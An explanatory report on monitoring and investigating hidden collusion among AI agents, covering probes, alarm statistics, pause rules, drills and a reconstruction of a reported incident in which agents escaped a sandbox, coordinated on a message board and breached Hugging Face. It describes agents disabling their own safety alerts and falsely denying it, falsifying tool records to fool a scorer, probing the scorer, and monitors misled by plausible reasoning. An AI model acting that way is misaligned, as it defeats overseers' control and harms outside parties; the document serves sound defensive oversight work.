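Four agents are a small group by 2026 standards. When Rose and colleagues ran eight agents, two of them colluding, detection remained almost perfect in the card game, but the highest-score test fell to 0.51 on the other tasks. The best method reached only 0.64 on those tasks, though it reached 0.74 when half the agents colluded.

Larger groups are harder to test because some innocent agents will score high by chance. In the example with five agents, a threshold of 2.3 kept false alarms to about 5% of groups. For 1,200 agents, the threshold would have to be about 3.9, and neither suspicious group in the table would come close to that. It makes more sense to test small sets of agents that the interaction graph connects.

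Agents might also behave differently if they know someone is monitoring them. Das, Ponde, More and Gupta (2026) address this question in *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, a study of multi-agent monitoring and models' awareness of being evaluated. In a small experiment, Rose and colleagues told all the agents in a new set of Qwen runs that they were under evaluation, and the agents still colluded. Across the unfamiliar tasks, the gap test's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.82 and the highest-score test's from 0.86 to 0.83, while the similarity measure's rose from 0.55 to 0.66.

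This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that knows it is under evaluation may not know that someone is recording its activations, or how to change them. Training is probably the greater danger because penalising high probe scores, like penalising written reasoning, might only teach a model to hide the signal. Developers should therefore keep the probe out of training.

### Mapping groups without examples of collusion

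Probes need examples of collusion, which most organisations do not have. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) instead use mutual information, as in the test on joint decisions, but calculate it between the activations of each pair of agents. They then look for the most natural way to divide the group.

Suppose agents A and B share 0.8 bits, C and D also share 0.8, and every other pair shares 0.1, for a total of 2.0 bits. Grouping A with B and C with D cuts four weak links totalling 0.4 bits, whereas grouping A with C and B with D would cut 1.8 bits. The first division is clearly better, and the average link inside its groups is eight times as strong as the average link between them.

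Searching for the smallest cut alone would often separate one quiet agent from everybody else. The method therefore minimises

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)}+\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

where *A* and *B* are now the two sides of the division, the cut is the total strength of the links between them, and the volume of a side is the sum of its members' links. Trying every division soon becomes impossible, since 30 agents allow more than 500 million, so Berg and colleagues use a standard approximation from linear algebra. An investigator can repeat the procedure inside each group to find subgroups, or over time to see agents change sides.

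In one experiment, Berg and colleagues trained 12 small neural networks in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. Agents earned more by choosing the same action as their group, with a bonus of 0.5 for matching their partner. The researchers report that the method recovered this planned structure. It also correctly found no coalition among agents that behaved alike but were not linked internally. Tests on behaviour can mistake such agents for a coalition.

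The researchers' evidence from language models is less direct. They had a single model read descriptions of teams and treated positions in the text as separate agents. The method found the teams, but when the stated team labels conflicted with the interactions described, it grouped agents by label. That would be a serious weakness in an investigation, because two colluding agents may well officially belong to different teams.

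The method will also divide agents into groups when no meaningful division exists, so an investigator should ignore the result unless links inside the groups are much stronger than links between them. Shared prompts can create links between agents that are not colluding. Because the method examines agents in pairs, it can miss a signal that exists only in a combination of three, like the one split between two file names. For now, the map is more useful for choosing which agents to investigate than for showing that they colluded.

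### When agents exchange activations directly

Some new systems let agents communicate by passing activations directly from one model to another instead of writing text, which can make the exchange several times faster. The transcript then records the agents' actions but not what they told each other.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for hidden coordination and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders try to keep prices low. The monitor is trained only on innocent exchanges. It first checks whether the activations associated with a message are unusual. If they are, it compares the receiver's likely bids with the bids the receiver would be likely to make if the message were blocked or replaced with an innocent one. Finally, it uses a second neural network to identify features that rarely or never occur in innocent messages, which may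 help a person interpret the alarm.

The comparison of bids does most of the work. If *p* is the distribution of bids with the suspect message and *q* the distribution without it, the score is

$$S_2=\max\left(0,\;\mathbb{E}_q[a]-\mathbb{E}_p[a]\right)+5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part of the score measures how far the message lowers the average bid, and the second measures any change in the distribution of bids, even one that doesn't change the average. Suppose a bidder would normally choose between 10 and 20 with equal probability, but chooses 10 nine times out of ten after receiving the message. Its average bid falls by 4 and the second part is about 1.8, so the score is about 5.8.

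The full monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents used models from the same family, and 0.854 when the families differed and software had to translate between their activations. These averages also include collusion through ordinary text. In separate tests with 25 to 100 bidders, which did not include text collusion, the monitor's AUROC was at least 0.917.

The test conditions were very favourable for detection. The researchers planted a fixed signal designed to cause low bids and told the receiver to expect a private message. The monitor also always had the matching innocent run. In the larger auctions, the bid comparison scored a perfect 1.00 on its own, while the check for unusual activations scored 0.50 to 0.67. With 100 bidders, the monitor inspected at most 20 exchanges, although 9,900 directed pairs were possible, but the researchers had scheduled the exchanges and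 knew where to look. A company could meet some of these conditions if it ran the agents itself and could replay their decisions. Without a replay, it would have to rely on the weaker checks.

### Who can run these tests

All these methods need activations, and a customer who uses a closed model over the internet normally receives only text. Rose and colleagues write that a company running its own group of agents has full access to their activations, but this is true only if the company also runs the underlying model. A bank that builds 50 agents on a closed model controls their prompts, tools and permissions but cannot see their activations. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so lack of access to activations was not the obstacle in that case.

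Organisations can get access to a model's internal states by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The computing costs are modest. Rose and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on a workstation with two graphics processors and trained their probes on ordinary processors. However, the organisation is limited to the open model's capabilities, must train a new probe when it changes models, and needs to employ someone who can tell a good probe from a bad one.

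An organisation does not have to store every activation. Doing so for a 10,000-token transcript from Qwen3-32B would take about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes per value. Rose and colleagues use only the last token of each message at five layers, which takes about 50 kilobytes per message. An organisation can also keep the complete text, including the agent's private instructions, and recompute the activations later with the same version of the model.

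For closed models, the developer could run the probe. It would make sense for the developer to give the customer a score for each message and let the customer combine them, because the customer knows which agents worked together. The developer should also state the versions of the model and the probe, and compare each score with those of innocent agents on similar tasks. Every probe has its own scale, so without this comparison a customer could not combine scores for agents from two developers.

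Under this arrangement the developer is judging its own product. A customer could check the scores by telling two test agents to collude and seeing whether their scores rise, though this would test only instructed collusion, which probes detect best. The developer would have reason to limit how many scores it provides, because someone planning a scheme could keep rewording the agents' instructions until the scores no longer looked suspicious. Reporting only alarms would reduce that risk, but the customer could not then combine mildly suspicious scores from several agents into evidence against the group.

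An outside evaluator could examine a closed model under a confidentiality agreement and publish how well the developer's probe works. Developers already give some evaluators this kind of access before release. The published results would give customers better grounds for trusting the probe's scores. However, the evaluator would not see how a customer's agents interact after deployment, so someone would still have to run the probe while those agents are in use.

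A marketplace may host some agents itself while others run on outside companies' computers. Kaur and colleagues tested how well a marketplace could reduce collusion with access to only some of the colluding agents' activations. With full access to every colluder, replacing suspect activations with innocent ones cut the share of very low bids by 47 percentage points. When the marketplace had this access to three quarters of the colluders and could only give the rest written instructions, the share fell by 39 points. With access to a quarter, it fell by 16 points. Giving all the colluders written instructions alone reduced it by 2 points.

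## From an alarm to a decision

A monitor or a statistical test produces a score, and a score above a threshold that somebody has chosen raises an alarm. A person or another model then reviews the alarm, and if the reviewer can't find an innocent explanation, someone with the authority to stop the agents does so. False alarms can easily overwhelm this process at the start, because hidden coordination is presumably rare and an organisation has to look for it among a great many innocent agents.

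### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company checks 100,000 groups of agents a day and 10 of them are coordinating. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 and about 1,000 innocent groups. Reviewing each flagged group takes 15 minutes, so the company needs about 252 hours of review a day, or 42 people doing six hours each. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, there would be only about 10 false alarms and the reviews would take less than five hours.

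These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows how often real agents coordinate. A company can put its own estimates into the formula for the probability that an alarm is real:

$$P(\text{coordinating}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here *π* is the share of groups that are coordinating, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The probability that an alarm is real is 0.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 47% at a rate of 0.01%. If only one group in 100,000 were coordinating, the detector with the 1% rate would create almost as much work as before, but only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

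Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. Rose and colleagues' best method reached 38% recall on Llama outside the card game. At that recall, the company's reviewers would find about four real cases among 1,000 false alarms.

### Staged review and combined signals

A company can reduce the work by giving most traffic a quick check and only the suspicious part a more thorough one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a four-layer system, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how the first three layers work. Probes that are deliberately oversensitive screen the model's activations. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can write and run code in an isolated environment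 to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI adds an automated comparison with network logs before the system alerts a person.

The table applies this idea to the 100,000 groups. In the staged versions, a reviewer model reads every alarm from the original detector and passes on 90% of the real ones. In the combined versions, the company runs two detectors with independent errors, each with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

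| Arrangement | Real cases reaching people | False alarms reaching people | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 1,000 | 252 |
| Staged, reviewer passes on 2% of false alarms | 8.1 | 20 | 7 |
| Staged, reviewer passes on 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 52 |
| Combined, both detectors must flag the group | 8.1 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Combined, either detector is enough | 9.9 | 1,990 | 500 |

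How much a second alarm adds depends on whether the two detectors' errors are independent. An alarm from one of these detectors multiplies the odds of coordination by 90, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. With independent errors, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 90 again, which makes coordination almost as likely as not. But if both detectors react to the same sensitive topic, the second alarm adds very little. A company therefore gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as an unexpected arrow in the interaction graph and an excess of joint approvals, than by having two similar models read the same transcript.

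Another problem with staging is that nobody reviews the cases the first check misses. OpenAI therefore sends on a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. In the example, the detector misses one coordinating group a day, and a 5% sample would include one of these groups about every 20 days. That is poor protection, but over a year it would give the company some idea of how much it was missing. The sample would contain almost 5,000 groups a day, so a model would have to do most of the reading. For its frontier training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the reviewer model.

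As NDTV Profit describes it, OpenAI's investigating agent follows one agent's history across its transcripts, so it could still miss a scheme split between two agents.

### Deciding when to stop the agents

Reviewers rarely reach certainty quickly, so an organisation needs a rule for acting without it. Let *p* be the probability that a group is coordinating, *L* the extra harm it would do if it kept running during the investigation, and *C* the cost of a pause. On average, pausing is the cheaper choice when

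$$pL > C$$

If a pause costs 2,000 dollars in lost work and waiting would cost 100,000 if the agents are coordinating, the company should pause them whenever the probability of coordination is above 2%. A single alarm from the detector in the example puts the probability at only 0.9%, so it should go to a reviewer first. If an independent detector confirms the alarm, the probability rises to about 45%, and the company should pause the agents before investigating further. A pause that saves the agents' state so that they can resume later is much cheaper than cancelling the run, so the company can reasonably pause on weaker evidence.

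In the plan it published in August 2026, OpenAI aims to have its monitors notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

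This is a better rule than the one its on-call staff seem to have followed in June, when they traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the run continue. But it works only if false alarms are rare. Suppose reviewers fail to rule out one false alarm in 20 within the half hour. With 1,000 false alarms a day, they would order 50 needless pauses, and researchers would soon demand exemptions. With 10 a day, they would order one needless pause every two days.

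OpenAI is also writing severity levels that determine who must be told about an alert. The triggers include attempts to bypass boundaries or other companies' security controls, and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Making coordination a separate trigger is sensible because it lets responders act before the agents break into anything. The protocol is meant to settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, contain the problem, have affected parties notified and approve a restart. OpenAI lists these decisions without saying who will make each one.

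An organisation should let the person on duty order a pause without asking anyone, but require a more senior person to approve the restart, preferably someone who doesn't depend on the results of the run. It should also make someone responsible for notifying outsiders. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and informed the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September.

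When agents are coordinating, stopping one of them may leave its partners running with the same files. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. For hidden coordination, it would also be useful to halt every agent that has read from or written to a particular shared place. The interaction graph can list those agents.

### What happened when real alarms went off

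OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is more specific than OpenAI's claim in August, but the company ran the replay itself and no one has published an independent check. The alert also followed the escape, not the messages. If OpenAI means the escape on the night of 9 July, agents had already been using the second message board for about a day.

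An incident on 20 September tested the human part of the process. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Mediafax, the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. With another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the run should have stopped within about 48 minutes of the escape, but it continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both report that the automatic shutdown failed.

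Detection was therefore fast, and the slow step was the one that should have been easiest to rehearse. OpenAI later found similar escapes whose severity its monitors had underrated. Mediafax adds that when an agent failed to get the information it wanted, the company's process sometimes counted the agent as not having reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone through. Someone reviewing a message board could make the same mistake about a note that no other agent has answered yet.

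In October, agents interfered with the alarms. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol that an employee had asked to create evaluation tasks without sending messages about the work. The agent used this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was migrating a program removed the monitoring and falsely told the user that it hadn't. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that neither case received the top severity rating and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI said publicly that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

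Neither case involved coordination, but an agent that can turn off the alerts can do so for a whole group. Agents should not have permission to change the monitor or its settings. The monitor should also send a regular signal to a separate system that raises an alarm when the signal stops, because otherwise a monitor that has been turned off looks the same as one that has detected nothing.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to the responsible staff work only during office hours, and that for internal Codex traffic they are switched off. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours. The alert of 27 June and the agents' breach of Hugging Face both came on Saturdays, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July and the September escape came on Sundays. Keeping one reviewer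 on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time people, before holidays and sick leave.

METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed from May to July. An agent could also postpone monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. If the unreviewed traffic were spread randomly, 19% of agent pairs would include at least one unmonitored agent, so a 10% gap is more serious for detecting hidden coordination than it sounds.

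### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ordinary deployers

Anthropic reviews transcripts of its internal use after the fact, using monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. According to Diario TI, it samples only 0.2% of some traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. If the company samples transcripts independently, it has a one in 250,000 chance of picking both sides of a particular exchange. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later.

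METR examined Anthropic's arrangements twice in 2026. In March, David Rein found that changing one setting made monitoring much less likely, and that a software error let calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts) go unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the error in less than 24 hours. In October, METR concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. It also found that human review ran days behind, which is soon enough to support an investigation but too late to stop agents that finish a job in hours.

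Google DeepMind proposes measuring monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect problems and its response time. These are the right measures, but to detect hidden coordination the company should measure coverage of groups of agents as well as single agents. A prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents. The company says that most of the flagged events reflected misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent, which is roughly what we would expect if hostile intent is rare. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system, and the company has not said which parts of its plan are in use.

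Companies that only deploy agents have much less guidance. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually expose more of the business to possible harm. Their guide covers how to identify and analyse risks, but leaves each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable and what to do about them. They also say that governance of multi-agent systems lacks established standards.

A small company can probably review every alarm, but its reviewer may well dismiss a real one out of habit. If the company checks 200 groups a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about two false alarms a day, which take half an hour to review. If one group in 10,000 is coordinating, a real case will occur about once every 50 days. The reviewer will dismiss around 100 false alarms in that time.

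### Drills

An organisation can find out whether its staff would notice a rare event by staging one. Airports do this when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. To stage hidden coordination, an organisation might script two agents to agree, through folder names, that one will process odd-numbered invoices and the other even-numbered ones. This doesn't change any payments. The response team doesn't know about the drill, but a controller outside the team does and can end it if something goes wrong.

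The controller should record when the exchange appears in the logs, when a detector flags it, when a reviewer opens the alert, when the reviewer recognises that two agents are involved, and when someone with authority orders a pause. Unlike a pass or fail result, these times can show whether the organisation needs a better detector or a shorter route to the person in charge. Staff should treat every alarm as real, and the controller should reveal a drill only after staff have made their decision. Otherwise staff will get used to asking whether an alarm is a drill, and may dismiss a real incident as one.

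Passing a few drills proves less than it seems to. If staff notice each drill with probability *q*, they notice all of *n* independent drills with probability *qⁿ*. The lowest detection rate that is still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

$$q_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 successes in 20 drills, this gives a lower bound of about 86%. A team that notices only 86% of cases would still succeed in all 20 drills about 5% of the time. It takes 29 successes in a row to support a rate above 90%, 59 for 95%, and 299 for 99%. With one miss, 20 drills support only a rate above about 78%, and supporting 99% takes 473 drills instead of 299.

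At one drill a week, 299 drills would take almost six years, and by then the models and the staff would have changed. A company can instead test the automatic part separately, by running hundreds of planted exchanges through its logs and detectors overnight. If all 299 automated tests succeed and staff handle 20 out of 20 of the resulting alerts, the company can be at least 90% confident that its overall detection rate is above about 85%.

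The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and resemble real cases. Planting 20 notes in the same folder is close to repeating one drill 20 times, and finding them provides no evidence that the organisation would detect agents that coordinate through their bids. An organisation should vary the channel, the time of day and the staff on duty, and report results for each channel separately. Someone who didn't design the detectors should write the drills. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test, among other things, whether its monitors cover every internal use and would detect a rogue deployment.

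Checking whether a monitor catches the problems that employees happen to report is an easier test. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post on OpenAI's earlier monitoring, a reader objected that catching everything employees had reported was a low bar. The reply was that a model would first have to think of a way to evade the monitor, and would probably reveal this in its reasoning. That was reasonable for models whose reasoning was easy to monitor, but OpenAI has since found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

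OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous exercises, close to drills, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. These exercises can reveal an open channel. To learn whether anyone would notice agents using it, OpenAI would also have to run the exercises without telling the people who receive the alerts.

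### When models recognise the test

Agents may behave differently if they recognise a drill. Suppose the organisation leaves a tempting message in a shared folder to see whether ordinary agents will act on it. An agent that suspects a test might ignore the message, and the organisation would then underestimate the risk. Recognising the drill matters little when the agents follow a script, because the organisation is then testing its detectors and staff.

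Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming", or considering what an evaluation is testing for, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But an organisation can't assume that misconduct will be as frequent in real use as it is in a test.

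OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 include unauthorised coordination, which it defines as carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. The definition covers an agent that obeys a note on a message board, but not agents that match their behaviour without exchanging requests. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so organisations will have to keep rebuilding their drills.

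The monitor is usually a language model too, and what it reads can mislead it. It may flag a planted conversation because the conversation looks artificial, which makes the monitor appear better than it is. A convincing excuse can make it miss actions it should flag. In an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it couldn't, probably because the reasoning made the actions sound justified. Some drills should therefore include agents that write down a plausible reason for what they are doing, and the organisation should run its monitor on those drills both with and without that reasoning.

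## Reconstructing a case after the fact

After stopping the agents, an organisation still has to find out which of them coordinated and what they did together. The METR and Redwood Research inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much work this can take. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning.

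Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens. If the average was three million, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for one transcript and more than a century of full-time work for all of them. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI analysts, mainly agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysing one week of agent activity used roughly $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

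OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the analysts could read, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At three million tokens per transcript, this cut a full pass through the set from over an hour and a half to about ten minutes. The higher limit mattered a lot because the investigators made a dozen such passes in a six-day inquiry.

### Choosing the transcripts

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the investigators needed the transcripts of those that had coordinated. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a natural first step in a security investigation, but it produces a poor sample for studying coordination because it favours agents that took part in the attack over those that gave advice, built tools or stayed out of it. An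 investigator who sees only attackers cannot tell how many agents found the board without attacking anyone.

On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 attack-related messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, even though OpenAI had selected the set by looking for the attack.

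For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts of the two models involved for any mention of the board's location on the package server. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This new search rule was simple enough for an outsider to understand, and it did not depend on what an agent did after finding the board. The investigators could now estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

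From the larger set, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of an agent that was handing out work to the others. They had earlier taken it for a phase of some project.

### Linking messages to agents

The part of the server that the agents used as a board contained about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". The agents used this prefix because their tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so these names appeared first. The investigators examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate messages.

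Even the figure of 1.2 million greatly overstates how much the agents talked, because 87% of the entries were fragments of files. To share a file, an agent had to split it into hundreds or thousands of these fragments. The investigators searched for numbered fragments, put them in order and tried to decode the result. They identified about 63,000 other messages and about 5,900 files, and could decode 4,489 of the files. Anyone who only counted entries would have ranked an agent that uploaded one large file above an agent that sent hundreds of instructions.

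To trace which agents had read whose messages, an AI analyst went through each transcript in sections. From each section it picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important the agent had read, counting a message as read only if the agent had done something with it. The investigators then matched the two lists across transcripts. This method produces the arrows of an interaction graph without a server log of who read what, but it leaves out less important messages. It also produced about 110,000 apparently different messages, more than the board contained, probably in large part because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

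The agents chose their own names, so the investigators did not know at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace nearly every message to a transcript, they found that it usually did. On 13 July, however, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. Nineteen had published keys for this by the end of the day.

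The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. They looked for steps at which an agent saw the real time, for instance in a web server's reply, and assumed that the steps in between took equally long. If the agent saw the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimate for a step *k* between them is

$$t_k=t_a+\frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b-t_a)$$

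If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the investigators would estimate that it reached step 220 at about 10:10. They tested this method by hiding known times and predicting each one from those around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, which made the test easier than the real task. However, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. This accuracy is enough to follow an attack over several days, but not to tell which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

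### Influence or coincidence

Copies of one model that face the same problem will often have the same idea. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox and announced it on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own mailbox. The investigators believe it came up with the idea independently, because its reasoning shows that it was dealing with an overcrowded board and thought it was introducing a new convention. Someone who had only the timestamps would conclude that it had copied the first agent. The earliest clear case of copying the investigators found came several hours after the second mailbox was created, when a third agent inspected another agent's mailbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention.

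The best evidence of coordination is a message that changed what its reader did. In one case, an agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to consent or object. Another agent decided that this would be social engineering and vetoed it. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and apparently dropped the plan. The transcripts contain both sides of the exchange and the reason for the change.

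Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn how the test was scored. Self-interest does not explain this very well, although some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing.

The inquiry also shows how the agents divided up the work. The agent that the investigators had mistaken for a phase sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts contained work from it, received directly or through other agents. It was an important coordinator, but stopping it would have left most of the assignments in place.

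The inquiry also changed the explanation of the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to derive the answer to any ExploitGym task, so they were not mainly looking for answers. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. An AI analyst found an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and judged it the main motive of about 60%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the figures are tentative.

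### What 100 messages can show

Wijk and colleagues repeated their completeness check with the larger set of transcripts. They drew another 100 messages from the week of 7 to 13 July, leaving out files. For 93, an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither.

Two of the messages without a matching action came from an agent whose working environment had been reset, which erased part of its transcript and memory. The agent later came across its own messages and did not remember sending them.

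The investigators conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The best estimate is 99%, but if the true share were only 95.3%, a sample of 100 would still give a result this good about one time in 20. "At least 95%" would therefore be a safer conclusion from the sample alone. By the same calculation, the 93 exact matches support the claim that the transcripts contain at least 87% of the writing actions. The investigators estimate a bit over 90%.

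The check measures the share of messages, not the share of agents. An agent that wrote a single message had less than a 0.2% chance of appearing in the sample, and an agent that only read messages had no chance. The sample also came from one board, so it does not cover the agents' communication through other parts of the package server and some outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, but the investigators did not examine this estimate carefully. Their scans suggest that little unauthorised communication happened outside the server.

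A complete set of transcripts can still contain false entries. In one investigation, a search found 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, in which agents had deliberately falsified some record of their tool use. Every case found was in a small, obvious test, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, so 96 is a minimum, and subtler falsification would be harder to find. Investigators should therefore check important actions against a record the agent could not reach. For example, if a transcript shows an upload to another company at 14:02, that company's server logs should show it too.

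### AI analysts and the agents they study

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far more than the investigators could check. The analysts made errors that no one caught for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators themselves read many messages and selected passages, but these were often hard to interpret without the surrounding context.

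The analysts may also have been too sympathetic. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. This sort of bias could make the agents look better than they were, even if no analyst lied. The investigators did not notice any analyst lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have.

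Using models from different developers would reduce the risk, and it would also help investigators estimate what they have missed. Suppose two AI analysts separately search for agents that joined an attack. One finds *n*₁ = 600, the other finds *n*₂ = 580, and *m* = 540 are on both lists. If people have removed the false alarms and the analysts' errors are independent, the total number of attackers is about

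$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{600\times 580}{540}\approx 644$$

Together the analysts found 640 agents, so they probably missed about four. If the analysts were two copies of one model, they would tend to miss the same agents, and the estimate would be too low.

### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI set the inquiry's period as 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. For the days before 7 July, the investigators saw essentially one transcript. OpenAI covered its own response in a separate report, where it concedes that some early signals could have led it to act sooner, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

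OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public, except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers cannot verify it.

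The investigators also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could restart the agents without the board, or with tasks they could solve, and see what changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By that standard, the inquiry was much better equipped to establish what the agents did than why they did it.

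Critics have objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. They also argue that an inquiry is not independent if the company can edit the report and decide whether to let the investigators in next time. Wijk and colleagues answer that they took no payment apart from the credits and that they stand by their findings. But they also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. This candid admission concedes a good part of the objection. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader data after they had pointed out the gaps, which makes the harsher charge of a cover-up less convincing. OpenAI was not required to make this much public, as Platformer notes, and another company could refuse to do so.

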